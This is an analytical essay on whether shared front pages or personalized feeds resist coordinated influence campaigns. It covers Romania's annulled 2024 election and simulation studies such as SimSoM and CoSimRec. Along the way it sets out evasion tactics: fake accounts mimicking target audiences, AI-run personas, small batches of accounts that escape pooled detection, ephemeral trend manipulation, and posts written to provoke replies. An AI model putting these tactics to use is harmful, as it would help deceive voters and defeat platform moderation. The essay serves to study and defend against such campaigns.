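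The same rule protects honest posts from organized reporting. X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect on its rank. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cautions that the reports could still influence moderation or other systems outside the ranking formula.

To get around this, an operator could make its fake accounts behave like the people it wants to reach. Accounts that spend weeks watching dairy videos and answering farmers would come to resemble Ana in the model's data, and their likes might then help a post reach her. People would find this tedious, but AI agents could do it cheaply. No platform has published a test of this tactic, so how well it works is unclear.

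A fake account gains more if real people follow it back. When two users follow each other, X can raise the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 on their original posts. If Ana and the new account in the example followed each other, the 0.75 multiplier would also no longer apply to the false claim, and its score for her would rise from 0.32 to about 1.03. A friendly persona with a few thousand mutual followers may therefore be worth more than a very large number of purchased likes. It also takes longer to build, and the operator loses it if X bans the account.

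Platforms can also see what all the accounts do. For each request, X loads data that includes the user's IP address, the network of mutual follows and a record of posts already shown. Accounts that vary their wording can still share addresses, sign-up dates or habits. X also applies 26 extra checks to a post when the viewer doesn't follow its author, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. One of them uses a spam filter that X has deliberately set to catch as much as possible, even if it blocks some honest posts. A suspected campaign account may therefore keep its followers but lose access to everyone else.

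Publishing the rules helps operators too, a risk the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* raised when Twitter released its code in 2023. X is now testing a tool that tells users which labels may have limited the visibility of their posts in the past month. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, an account needs at least ten posts in that month to use the tool, and X has so far offered it to a random group of accounts at least a year old. An operator with enough old accounts might learn which of them X suspects.

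These defenses are hard for outsiders to judge. Anyone can see the Hacker News front page, but only TikTok knows what it showed to each user. When a government accuses a campaign of exploiting a personalized feed, the public has to rely largely on what the company and the authorities choose to release.

### Romania's annulled election

The best-known example of this problem is Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist independent who had polled in single digits, won the first round on November 24 with about 23% of the vote. He had campaigned mainly on TikTok and declared that he had spent nothing.

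On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis declassified reports by the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The reports described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of the accounts dated from 2016 and had done very little until November 11. The reports also said that organizers had coordinated supporters through the messaging app Telegram, and that one TikTok user had paid $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. In a separate paid campaign, influencers described an ideal president without naming anyone, and commenters filled in Georgescu's name. On December 6, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. Romania voted again in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from running, and Nicușor Dan won.

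TikTok denied that it had favored Georgescu. Around the time of the first round, it reported removing 78 accounts that had promoted him, with 1,781 followers in total. It later reported a network of about 27,000 accounts, run by a seller of fake engagement, that had promoted Georgescu and the nationalist party AUR.

The company's own reports therefore confirm that fake accounts worked in Georgescu's favor, but not that the 25,000 accounts in the intelligence reports were a single network under one command. The intelligence reports suggested that a state was involved and pointed to similar Russian operations elsewhere, but they gave no proof that Russia ran this one. Part of the money may have come from inside Romania. The investigative outlet Snoop reported in December 2024 that the tax authority had traced the payments for the ideal-president campaign to the National Liberal Party, which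 had its own candidate.

The effect on votes is even less certain. Georgescu also had real supporters, and a video that real people watch to the end will spread on TikTok without help from fake accounts. Separating the effect of fake accounts from that of real support would require knowing how many of his views came from recommendations triggered by fake engagement. TikTok might be able to estimate that number, but it has not published one.

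Very little of the campaign, as officials described it, depended on AI, although the court listed the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence among its reasons for annulling the vote. The declassified reports described paid influencers, dormant accounts, coordinated volunteers and repetitive comments, all of which existed before generative AI. A language model could have written more varied comments, which might have made the accounts harder to find. The expensive part was getting popular people to post, and TikTok's recommender provided the reach.

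The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on December 17, 2024, under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections. The Commission was investigating whether TikTok had done enough to stop coordinated manipulation of its recommender and to control paid political content. The case was still open on October 8, 2026, when DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported that the Commission was asking TikTok for more evidence. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Hodea's *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri* (2026).

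In November 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported that the Commission had told TikTok to change the feed. The finding concerns how recommendations can draw users into more and more of the same harmful material. It doesn't settle whether TikTok failed to protect the Romanian election.

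## Is one scarce list harder to flood than millions of separate ones?

The argument over Romania stalled because only TikTok has the view counts needed to settle it. An example with invented numbers can at least show which quantities matter.

A hypothetical campaign generates 1,000 posts that make the same false claim in different words. It submits them to a site with a shared front page, where voters and moderators stop 999 of them. The remaining post reaches the front page, where 300,000 people could see it. The campaign also submits all the posts to a platform with personalized feeds, which tests each one on 300 people, so together they could also get 300,000 views. On both sites, one viewer in 1,000 recognizes the fake and reports it, and each site removes a post after ten reports.

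On the shared page, the tenth report comes after about 10,000 views and triggers removal, so the other 290,000 readers never see the claim. On the personalized platform, each post gets 0.3 reports on average, and the chance that any post gets ten is practically zero. Viewers file about 300 reports in all, which would be enough to remove 30 posts, but the reports are spread across so many posts that none is removed. The campaign gets 30 times as many views as it did on the shared page.

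A fake post lasts for about T ÷ r views, where T is the number of reports needed to remove it and r is the share of viewers who report it. With T = 10 and r = 0.001, that is 10,000 views. A post with a smaller audience will usually survive, no matter how many similar posts the campaign is running. Only r varies in the table.

| Viewers who report the fake | Campaign's views on the shared page | Campaign's views on the personalized platform |
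|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

### If few readers can tell

In the last row, the shared post draws three reports from 300,000 viewers and stays up. The shared page loses its advantage once fewer than about one viewer in 30,000 reports the fake. Researchers have measured how well people spot AI-written text, but r also depends on whether readers who spot a fake bother to report it. On a busy page, many may assume that somebody else has already reported it.

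Mistaken reports are also a bigger problem for the shared page. If one reader in 20,000 reports a true story because they dislike it, a story with 300,000 views collects 15 reports and the ten-report rule removes it. The same story shown to 300 people would stay up. A site with large audiences therefore needs a better rule than a fixed count.

*Leveraging the Crowd to Detect and Reduce the Spread of Fake News* (Kim, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) gives such a rule for deciding when to send a story to fact-checkers. Waiting for more flags makes it clearer whether a story is false, but more people see it in the meantime. The algorithm estimates from the flags and views so far how likely the story is to be false, then multiplies that by the rate at which new people are seeing it. A story that is spreading fast therefore gets an early check even on weak evidence. In tests on stories from Twitter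 and the Chinese platform Weibo, the algorithm beat a simple count of flags in most cases.

The data contained no flags, so the researchers simulated them, assuming that 30% of viewers would flag a false story and 1% would flag a true one. At 30%, a false story would collect ten flags after about 33 views, soon enough to stop it even with the small trial audiences in the example. The tests show how to use flags well, but not whether real readers would provide enough of them. The algorithm also did worse as the simulated viewers got worse at spotting fakes.

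### Getting onto the list

The result depends as much on the example's assumption that only one fake in 1,000 reaches the shared page as on the readers' skill. Product Hunt, a site where people launch new products, gives an idea of how often real lists accept ordinary submissions. Hunted.space's *Product Hunt Pulse* reports that the site received 30,317 launches over 30 days in late 2026 and featured 845 of them on its front page, or about 3%. If the fakes in the example did as well as the average launch there, 28 of them would get through. Each would get 10,000 views before readers removed it, for a total of 280,000, almost as many as on the personalized platform.

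Hacker News may be easier to get onto. Its moderator dang once estimated that it received about 1,300 stories a day, and its front page takes in perhaps 120. A scarce list therefore protects its readers only if fakes are much less likely than honest posts to get onto it. But a flood would stand out on a small site. A thousand extra stories in a day would nearly double Hacker News's submissions but barely change the number of posts on X. An operator could avoid detection by submitting three stories a day for a year instead.

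Scarcity limits how many posts can occupy the front page. Product Hunt's unfeatured launches more than doubled from one 30-day period to the next, while featured launches fell by 4.5%. The extra launches did not reach the front page, but honest newcomers also wait among the unfeatured launches.

The same thing happened on Show HN, the part of Hacker News where people present things they have built. Cnops (2026) found in *Is Show HN Dead?* that it received about 4,800 posts in January 2026, 15% of all stories on the site. Of those posts, 37% got no votes beyond the submitter's own, compared with 26% of other stories. At busy hours, a post stayed on the section's first page for about 2.9 hours. Cnops blames the number of projects that people can now build in a weekend, and no influence campaign was involved. But an operator could crowd out honest posts on purpose in the same way, since it takes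 only volume.

### Slow turnover

When posts are replaced slowly, a campaign gets fewer openings, but each post that succeeds stays up longer. Without reports, the two effects cancel out. Suppose the shared page in the example speeds up so that each post is replaced after 5,000 views. There are now 60 times as many openings, so a campaign with the same chance at each would win 60 places instead of one, for the same total of 300,000 views.

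Reports break the tie in favor of the slow page. A fake on the fast page draws about five reports before it expires, too few to remove it, so the campaign keeps nearly all of its 300,000 views. On the slow page, the campaign gets 10,000 views. Fast churn therefore gives a shared page the same weakness as the personalized platform, because no post stays up long enough to collect the reports needed to remove it. If readers can't recognize the fake, though, slow churn leaves one false story in front of everyone for a long time, which may do more harm than 60 brief ones.

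### If the platform adds up the evidence

The personalized platform does badly in the example because it counts each post's reports separately. If it can tell that the 1,000 posts belong together, perhaps from shared addresses or sign-up dates, it can add up their reports. The tenth report then arrives after about 10,000 total views, as on the shared page.

The platform gains less if it can sort the posts only into ten groups of 100. It then removes each group after 10,000 views, and the campaign gets 100,000 views in total. A group of fewer than about 33 posts will usually stay up, because its viewers together file fewer than ten reports. An operator who runs the accounts in unconnected batches of ten would lose almost nothing.

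Outsiders have pooled evidence in this way on X, where a user can undo a repost and then repost the same post to put it back into followers' timelines. In *Attentional DoS*, Toya, Sugano and colleagues (2026) searched 4.43 billion reposts of widely shared posts that X classed as Japanese, looking for accounts that had reposted the same post at least three times. They found nearly 900,000 posts that had been reposted this way. On 73% of them, only one account had done so, which looks like the work of a fan. By following the accounts from post to post, the researchers also found a group whose members had each done this to 100 or more posts. Several members sometimes repeatedly reposted the same post, and most of this overlapping activity promoted content written in Chinese characters, mainly commercial spam.

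The study analyzed a year of data after the fact. X has the same records in real time, as well as IP addresses and reports, so it should be able to do better. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that most methods for finding coordinated accounts look for behavior too similar to be independent, and AI agents can vary their posting times and style. They also warn that platforms have mixed motives, because fake accounts raise the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Pooling can also wrongly implicate innocent people, since, as Toya and colleagues note, a company's promotion can draw a crowd of reposts without any organized attack.

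### If the campaign wants only a few people

The shared page is the wrong tool for a campaign aimed at a small group. Suppose the campaign wants to reach 3,000 dairy farmers, who make up 1% of the page's readers. A post that falls after 10,000 views reaches about 100 of them, and most voters on a general page have little reason to upvote a story about milk. If the recommender on the personalized platform learns who responds and gives farmers a fifth of the trial views, they get 60,000 views, or 20 each.

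The operator might instead post the claim in a subreddit for dairy farmers, which is a shared list with a narrow audience. People who know what the law on small dairies contains would see it there. The recommender would also show it to farmers, but mostly to those who seem likely to engage with it, and a farmer who spots the error would be one of only 300 people shown that post in its trial.

### One list, one point of failure

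A campaign that captures a shared list reaches everybody who looks at it. For years campaigns did this to Twitter's trending topics, a short list of popular keywords for each country and for the world. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) describes how a group of accounts would tweet the same keyword at almost the same time and delete the tweets minutes later. Twitter updated the list every five minutes but did not check whether the tweets still existed, so the keyword trended anyway.

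Fake trends made up at least 47% of Turkey's top five daily trends on Twitter and at least 20% of the global top ten. The researchers found more than 19,000 fake trends and over 108,000 accounts used to create them, some stolen from real users who kept tweeting without noticing. A trend advertising a cafe attracted nobody, but one calling for Syrians to get out spread when real users argued about it. The researchers told Twitter about the attacks in 2019 and again in 2020, but the attacks were still going on in February 2021.

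Shared scrutiny failed here because the tweets that had put the keyword on the list were gone, so the millions of people who could see it had no post to report. However, a place on the list was less valuable than it looked. *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion* (2023) used fake trends from Turkey and India to estimate how many posts a place on the list adds to a topic, and Toya and colleagues describe the gain as statistically significant but modest.

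Voted lists have a deeper problem, the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many identities and outvotes everyone else. Traupman, a computer scientist at Berkeley, cites a proof that any reputation system that treats all accounts alike is vulnerable to this attack in theory. An attacker can copy the whole network of honest users, including their votes and friendships. A system with no accounts trusted from the start cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

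In *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, Tran, Min and colleagues (2009) designed a defense that counts votes only if they can reach a trusted user along links between people who know each other. Each link can carry a limited number of votes. If an attacker creates 10,000 accounts but real users have linked to only five of them, only about five fake votes are likely to get through. When the researchers applied this defense to voting records from the original Digg, they found hundreds of suspicious articles that Digg had marked as popular. They checked a sample by hand and judged that at least half showed strong evidence of an attack.

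This favors personalization in one respect, because each user can be the trusted starting point for his or her own ranking. A shared list needs somebody to choose the starting points for everyone, and a bad choice harms every reader. But the argument applies only to feeds built on links that are hard to fake. TikTok's feed recommends videos from accounts with no links at all, so the proof doesn't cover it. A following-only timeline comes much closer to meeting the condition.

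Digg's switch from open voting to a list of 1,000 chosen people can be read as this kind of repair. It gives the ranking a trusted starting point but lets those people decide what counts as news. When Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* reported the change, Digg had not explained how it now keeps bots out.

### One fake majority or many

Campaigns also fake agreement, which affects shared and personalized feeds differently. *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025) notes that people may keep quiet rather than contradict an apparent majority. On a shared page everyone sees the same false majority, so it can silence a whole community at once. But every expert and contrarian on the site sees it too, and a single good rebuttal can reach everyone.

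On personalized feeds, a campaign can build a separate false majority for each group. Each majority is smaller, but a farmer and a teacher would see different claims, and neither would see a rebuttal written for the other. Whether this is worse than one captured list depends on the campaign's goal. An operator who wants a whole country to believe that everyone agrees would gain more from capturing the shared list, while one who wants to set groups against each other would prefer separate feeds.

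### Are shared sites just poor targets?

This arithmetic may not matter, because influence campaigns target sites that reach many voters, and Hacker News, with around 5 million users a month by dang's estimate, may have seen few attempts. He also said that daily submissions had not grown since 2011. He attributed this to a limited supply of interesting stories, but submissions would probably have risen if the site had been under constant mass attack.

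Twitter's trends fit the objection well, since they were a shared list on a huge platform and campaigns gamed them for years. Digg fits it poorly, because bots arrived within hours at a new site with few users. Their operators wanted to exploit Digg's standing with Google, which suggests that attackers care about how valuable a place on the list is, and that audience size is only part of that value. Hacker News is valuable to start-ups looking for customers, so marketers have tested its defenses against fake votes even if governments haven't.

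To separate the effects of size and design, researchers would need to count attempts as well as successes. They could plant the same number of harmless invented stories on large and small shared lists and on large and small personalized feeds, with similar moderation, and measure the share of possible views each story gets. If design protects a site, that share should be smaller on shared lists than on personalized feeds of the same size. If the objection is right, the share should be about the same in both designs, and the small sites' clean record would be due to a lack of attempts.

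heise online's *More personalization* reported that Reddit decided to show new accounts personalized posts instead of r/popular, which is close to part of this test. The platform and most of its moderators stay the same, so Reddit could compare, before and after the change, how often new users viewed posts from accounts it later banned. Campaigns and bot detection will also have changed, which could distort the comparison. Reddit could avoid that by leaving a random tenth of new accounts on r/popular for a few months.

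## What do simulations show when only the feed's design is changed?

Reddit could run that comparison because it controls both the feed and the data. Outside researchers can't, and comparing Reddit with TikTok reveals little about the effect of their feeds because the platforms differ in so many other ways. They therefore use agent-based simulations, programs in which simulated users follow written rules for posting, reading and sharing. Researchers can run the same users through the same events twice, changing only the feed. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions in those rules.

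### Four networks and two ways of ordering posts

In *Platform architecture determines whether recommendation algorithms can shape information quality*, Saeed, Broniatowski and colleagues (2026) connected 10,000 simulated users in four ways, which differ mainly in which posts can enter a user's feed. In the Reddit-like network, users see only posts from groups they have joined. In the Twitter-like network, they see posts from accounts they follow. The Facebook-like network combines friends, groups and pages. In the TikTok-like network, everyone is connected to everyone, so any post can enter any feed.

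The researchers tried two feeds on each network. One showed the newest posts first, and the other ranked posts by how often users had reshared them. They ran each of the eight combinations ten times.

Every post gets a random quality score between −1 (misleading) and +1 (factual and informative). At each of 10,000 steps, the program picks a random user, who has a 45% chance of writing a new post. A user who doesn't post has a 25% chance of looking through a feed of ten posts for one to reshare. The post must exceed that user's minimum for quality and be strong enough to move them to share. The table shows results for the newest-first feed before the arrow and for popularity ranking after it. Average quality counts a post once for every user who saw it.

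| Network | Posts that anyone saw | Average viewers per seen post | Average quality seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-like | 0.8% → 0.8% | 1.4 → 1.4 | 0.364 → 0.364 |
| Facebook-like | 8.8% → 5.0% | 38 → 115 | 0.409 → 0.481 |
| Twitter-like | 7.5% → 3.5% | 43 → 180 | 0.423 → 0.482 |
| TikTok-like | 16.9% → 0.2% | 13 → 5,807 | 0.382 → 0.032 |

On the Facebook-like and Twitter-like networks, popularity ranking concentrated views on fewer posts and slightly raised the quality of what people saw. Saeed and colleagues explain that a post can spread on these networks only if one user after another finds it good enough to reshare. Ranking by reshares then promotes posts that have already passed this filter.

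#### How ten posts took over

On the TikTok-like network with popularity ranking, users saw only about ten of the roughly 4,460 posts in each run, the number that fit in one feed. These were among the earliest posts. The ranking counted reshares and ignored age, so the posts that filled the feeds first kept collecting reshares and newer posts could not displace them.

Scores are spread evenly between −1 and +1, so posts picked at random would average about zero. The average quality of 0.032 is close to that, so it doesn't mean that the ranking preferred bad posts. The averages of the ten runs ranged from −0.243 to +0.439, a span of 0.68. If each run had shown ten random posts, the span would typically be about 0.56, so the actual results look much like random selection.

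Poor posts probably survived because so many users saw them. A post with a quality of −0.5 is good enough for a quarter of all users, so among thousands of viewers somebody will reshare it. With newest-first ordering, the average post that anyone saw on this network had only 13 viewers, and a poor one could easily disappear before anyone reshared it.

The feed that Saeed and colleagues simulate isn't personalized, though they present the result as one about TikTok. It ranks one global pool by one count and doesn't predict what each user will like, so everybody sees nearly the same list. That is closer to a voted front page without flags, moderators or any penalty for age. Hacker News lowers a story's score as it ages, which rules out this kind of permanent takeover. The result is a good argument for score decay on a shared list, but weak evidence about TikTok's real recommender.

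The simulation also doesn't include an influence campaign. If it did, the campaign's obvious tactic would be to post first and stay on the page for the whole run. A real campaign could post first only on a new site, such as the relaunched Digg, and not on an established one.

#### Why nothing changed on the Reddit-like network

Popularity ranking made no detectable difference on the Reddit-like network, where every measure was the same to the last published digit. Saeed and colleagues conclude that groups keep the algorithm from mattering, and that reforming the ranking of such sites may be unnecessary. If they are right, dividing a site into communities would protect it whatever its ranking formula.

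However, the simulated Reddit was almost empty. It had 10,000 users and 100 groups but only 2,000 memberships, so at least 8,000 users belonged to no group and had nothing to read. The other users, at most 2,000, would have written about 900 posts in a run, or around nine per group. Since a feed holds ten posts, any ranking would have shown the same posts in most feeds.

The runs were also short. With 10,000 steps and 10,000 users, each user acted once on average, and more than a third never acted. Users saw about 36 posts per run, and each post had an average of 1.4 viewers, which left almost no chance for one post to become more popular than another. Real subreddits can have thousands of members who return every day. A fair test would need to give each user several groups and run long enough for posts to compete. The unchanged Reddit figures are therefore weak evidence that communities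 resist manipulation.

### Adding a campaign

SimSoM, a simulation from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, includes a group of fake accounts promoting bad content, which Saeed and colleagues left out. In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) started from a real network of 10,006 Twitter accounts active in June 2017, with 1.8 million follow links between them. They added about 500 fake accounts that follow one another and post only content with a quality of 0 on a scale from 0 to 1.

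Each user's feed holds the 15 most recent posts shared by the accounts that user follows. The limit stands for limited attention, because a person can read only so much and every fake post pushes out a real one. At each step a user either writes something new or reshares a post from the feed, with equal probability. The chance of choosing a particular post is proportional to

appeal × engagement × recency

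Appeal is how tempting the post is, whatever its quality. Engagement is how many times the user's friends have shared it, and recency falls as the post gets older. If two posts are equally recent, the user is as likely to reshare one with an appeal of 0.2 that three friends have shared as one with an appeal of 0.6 that one friend has shared, so false popularity can make up for weak content.

The fake accounts have three tactics:

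- Infiltration is getting real users to follow them. The model sets the probability that a real user follows any given fake account.
- Flooding is crowding out other posts, by posting very often or by faking engagement. It is measured by how many times more exposure fake posts get than real ones.
- Deception is making false posts tempting. The model sets the share of fake posts that have the maximum appeal.

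Truong and colleagues measured the average quality of the posts in real users' feeds and compared it with the same network without fake accounts.

| Tactic | Share of fake accounts each user follows | Quality left |
|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 10% | under 50% |
| Flooding, with 32 times the exposure | 1% | under 70% |
| Deception, with every fake post irresistible | 1% | about 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 1% | a little under 70% |
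| Infiltration with either flooding or deception | 10% | 40% |
| All three | 10% | 30% |

A user who follows 10% of the fake accounts follows about 50 of them and some 180 real ones. The fake accounts are roughly a fifth of the total, but they cut the quality of the feed by more than half because real users also pass the fake posts to each other. In the flooding and deception runs, each user already follows about five fake accounts, so the figures for those tactics include some loss from infiltration. This makes the two tactics look stronger than they otherwise would, but infiltration still did more damage.

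Language models make flooding and deception easy, since both depend on producing many posts or persuasive ones. In a following-only timeline, operators with unlimited text still have to persuade people to follow their accounts. AI-written personas may help with that too, but the simulation takes the number of followers as given, so it can't show how much.

SimSoM also can't show whether shared or personalized feeds resist influence campaigns better, because it models a following-only timeline, with neither Hacker News's votes nor TikTok's predictions about each viewer.

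#### Targeting influencers

In the simulation, fake accounts did less damage when they concentrated on popular users than when they gained the same number of followers at random. Popular users had many followers to pass the posts to, but their 15-post feeds filled up with fake posts that competed with one another, while most other users saw few of them. Targeting people with the same political leaning also backfired, because the posts circulated inside one closely connected group and soon became old.

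This seems to conflict with the Russian campaign Storm-1516, which relies on influencers. But SimSoM measures harm across the whole network, and a campaign may care about only one part of it. In the simulation, the targeted group was worse off than under random targeting, which is what an operator trying to reach dairy farmers would want. The model also gives every fake account the same number of followers whichever users it targets. A small operation may find it much easier to recruit one willing influencer than to gain a thousand ordinary followers, and Truong and colleagues leave campaigns with limited resources to future work.

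Most outside researchers have to rely on counting reshares, which may also understate the reach of fake posts. In the model, exposure was roughly ten times the number of reshares. When a post's reshares grew tenfold, its viewers grew about 6.3-fold if it was fake and about 3.6-fold if it was real, so two posts with the same number of reshares can have had audiences of quite different sizes.

### One popularity list against personalized lists

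*CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, July 2026) simulates the same campaign against a single popularity list and against personalized lists, using public records of what people read, watched and listened to. Each run has 200 users and 1,000 items, 40 of which belong to the campaign. The coordinated accounts interact with these 40 items 1,120 times over 30 steps, in short bursts. After each burst, the recommender updates and gives every ordinary user a new list of ten items.

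The researchers compared random lists, one popularity ranking, and a personalized ranking that combines popularity with each user's interests and the behavior of similar users. They measured the share of places in ordinary users' lists that the campaign took, and subtracted the share from a matched run without an attack. The table shows the difference in percentage points.

| Data | Random lists | One popularity ranking | Personalized ranking |
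|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
| Films | 0.0 | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Music | 0.0 | 47.0 | 39.4 |

Neither design was safer for every type of content. Personalization let the campaign capture three times as many places in news, made little difference for films and was slightly better for music. The researchers suggest that popularity lasts in music because people return to the same musicians, while news goes out of date quickly, but they did not test this explanation. The news result gives some support to shared lists, since news is closest to what an influence campaign would post. But real news sites don't rank stories by raw popularity, and the simulation has no readers who report fakes.

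The type of personalization could matter more than whether a feed is personalized at all. Two standard recommenders that learn each user's tastes from past behavior both let in few campaign items on the news and film data. On the music data, one gave the campaign an extra 25.9 points and the other only 1.5. Both learn from the same history, but they differ in how they treat items the user has not yet played. This suggests that comparing personalized feeds with shared feeds can hide large differences between personalized ones.

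When the researchers raised the number of users from 200 to 1,000 and kept the campaign the same size, the campaign's share of the music lists fell. This fits the view that a large audience is harder to capture, but Li and colleagues warn that the protection may disappear if the campaign grows with the site.

The simulation also tested ways to defend the lists. Lowering the rank of items with suspiciously synchronized activity reduced the campaign's share in all six combinations of data and ranking. Hacker News's voting-ring detector does something similar, but the simulated detector never made a mistake, unlike the real one. Penalizing posts with similar content, or reordering lists to make them more varied, often had no effect and sometimes raised the campaign's share, because these changes also removed some of the items competing with the campaign. These results are a reason to doubt that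 X gets much protection from separating similar posts in its For You feed.

Personalization did better in a smaller simulation. Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation*, modeled 200 users, 7% of them bots, and counted users as infected once they engaged with a fake post. On average, 47.6% of users were infected under a single popularity ranking, 40.5% with random recommendations and 26.3% when the feed matched posts to each user's interests. But the researchers gave fake posts a starting engagement of 1.5 and real posts 1.0, so the popularity ranking was bound to favor the fakes. They also chose the proportions of bots, followers and misinformation from their own impressions of social media, because they found no good published figures. The simulation shows that a popularity ranking amplifies whatever starts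 with an advantage, but not how large that advantage is in real life.

### Changing one part of X's formula

A platform can change what its feed promotes without replacing the feed. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) rebuilt the ranking algorithm that Twitter published in 2023 and calibrated a simulation with posts about the 2024 US election. They counted a post as low-credibility if it linked to a low-credibility site, because nobody has yet checked the claims in most new posts.

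They examined ranking by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, which can place a post high if people are likely to like and repost it, even if nobody is likely to reply. This gave low-credibility posts an advantage. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the engagement with low-credibility posts and 46% with high-credibility ones.

Changing the weights did little to close the gap in exposure, and sometimes widened it. Adding a threshold worked. The system lowers a post's whole score if it predicts too few replies and quotes, no matter how many likes it predicts. In the simulation, this moved exposure away from low-credibility posts without reducing overall engagement, and the finding held across 46 robustness checks.

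The threshold depends on replies being a sign of careful thought, which is doubtful for posts from an influence campaign. Ana, the dairy farmer in the earlier example, was more likely to reply to the false claim than to the storm warning, so a threshold on replies would let the claim through and might hold back the warning. Li and Gao studied ordinary posts with links, but a campaign that knew about the threshold would write posts that start arguments.

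### Simulated users that write

In all these simulations, posts are numbers. A newer kind of simulation uses language models as the users, which write posts, read one another's and change their opinions. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, ran 448 trials with seven small open-weight models. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas and evenly balanced opinions spent six rounds discussing a question of platform policy, such as whether to label AI content, by writing short posts and voting on one another's.

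Some agents saw only the topic, while others also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by likes from the group. By the end, the agents with the feed used more similar words. The increase was 0.008 for the four main models and 0.011 for the three larger ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 of how much their distinctive vocabulary overlapped. The effect was small but appeared for all four topics and six of the seven models.

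Agents that use similar words don't necessarily hold similar opinions. Among the main models, agents on the minority side were 3.9 percentage points less likely to keep their view when they had a feed, but most of this came from one model, and the result was inconclusive for the larger ones. The experiment also can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing other people's posts, because the agents without a ranked feed saw no posts. To isolate ranking, Usman and Williamson would need a group that sees five posts in random order.

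#### Do four fake accounts beat one?

Usman and Williamson also tested one of the main worries about AI swarms, that many apparent sources are more convincing than one. In some trials, one adversarial account posted an argument in every round. In others, four accounts wrote their own versions of the same argument. In both cases, each honest agent saw one adversarial post and four ordinary ones per round, so the campaign got 60 views per trial.

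The four accounts did not reliably shift opinion more than one account did. On an opinion scale from −3 to +3, they moved the main models 0.057 points further toward the campaign's side, but moved the larger models 0.040 points less. Both differences could easily be due to chance. This suggests that much of the apparent power of coordinated accounts comes from reaching more people, or reaching them more often, so a feed's design would matter mainly through the reach it allows.

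However, the test was mild. Agents saw at most one adversarial post at a time, always alongside four honest ones, so the experiment never created the synthetic consensus that worries Schroeder and colleagues. It also placed the adversarial posts in the feed regardless of votes, so it did not test whether a ranked list would have kept them out.

### What the models can say about people

Simulated people can differ from real ones in ways that change the result. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (October 2026) kept the feed, the network, the news stories and the possible actions the same and changed only the text describing each agent's persona. It attributes the polarization in simulations with language models to how the researchers wrote the personas. If a small change in a description can produce more or less polarization, a difference between two feeds in a single simulation may disappear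 when the personas are rewritten.

Language models also read feeds differently from people. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real Twitter posts. Adding two news posts at random places raised the agents' engagement with news from 0.03 to 0.23 actions per step. Putting the same posts at or near the top raised it to 1.62, seven times as much. In the r/popular screenshot experiment, moving a post from the top to ranks 6 to 10 lowered the odds that people chose it by only about 40%. The two studies compared different positions, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the agents may well exaggerate the effect of a high rank. A model receives the entire feed as one text and answers once, while a person scrolls, gets bored and stops. A study with real people showed a similar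 pattern for adding news, but the researchers had no such check for moving it to the top.

Researchers usually assume how much the campaign persuades people instead of measuring it. In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) set 1,000 AI operators against 10,000 simulated civilians and compared each run with a matched one that had no operators. In one set of runs, the civilians' trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points more on a 10-point scale when the operators were active. But a language model rated how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula multiplied that rating by factors such as the civilian's trust in the source, so a persuasive post from a trusted source was bound to move opinion. The researchers say their results do not estimate persuasion in the real world.

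Measuring what happened inside a simulation can be difficult. In an earlier stage of their work, Usman and Williamson searched for agents who had repeated a false claim. A keyword search found none, although some posts clearly restated the claim in other words. Comparing posts by meaning didn't separate agreement from rebuttal, and two AI judges gave the same label only 43.6% of the time. The researchers therefore decided not to rank any defenses against misinformation.

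Simple rules avoid these problems, but a simulation can match real data for the wrong reason. SimSoM's developers once published a model without bots that seemed to explain why true and false news spread equally well on Facebook. *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019), the first version of the SimSoM paper, reports that they retracted the earlier paper after finding an error in its analysis, and that the corrected model reproduced the pattern only after they added fake accounts. The current version of SimSoM also matches observations of how low-quality news spreads on Twitter, which is some reason to trust it. But other mechanisms could produce the same pattern, and SimSoM ignores search, recommendations and differences between users.

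Simulations are most useful for showing that something can happen under stated conditions, or that a general claim is false. CoSimRec's results provide an exception to the claim that a single popularity ranking always resists coordination better than personalized lists, which is enough to reject it. Saeed and colleagues showed that a popularity list without decay can lock in its earliest posts even without an attacker. Neither result gives the probability that a real campaign would succeed on Hacker News or TikTok.

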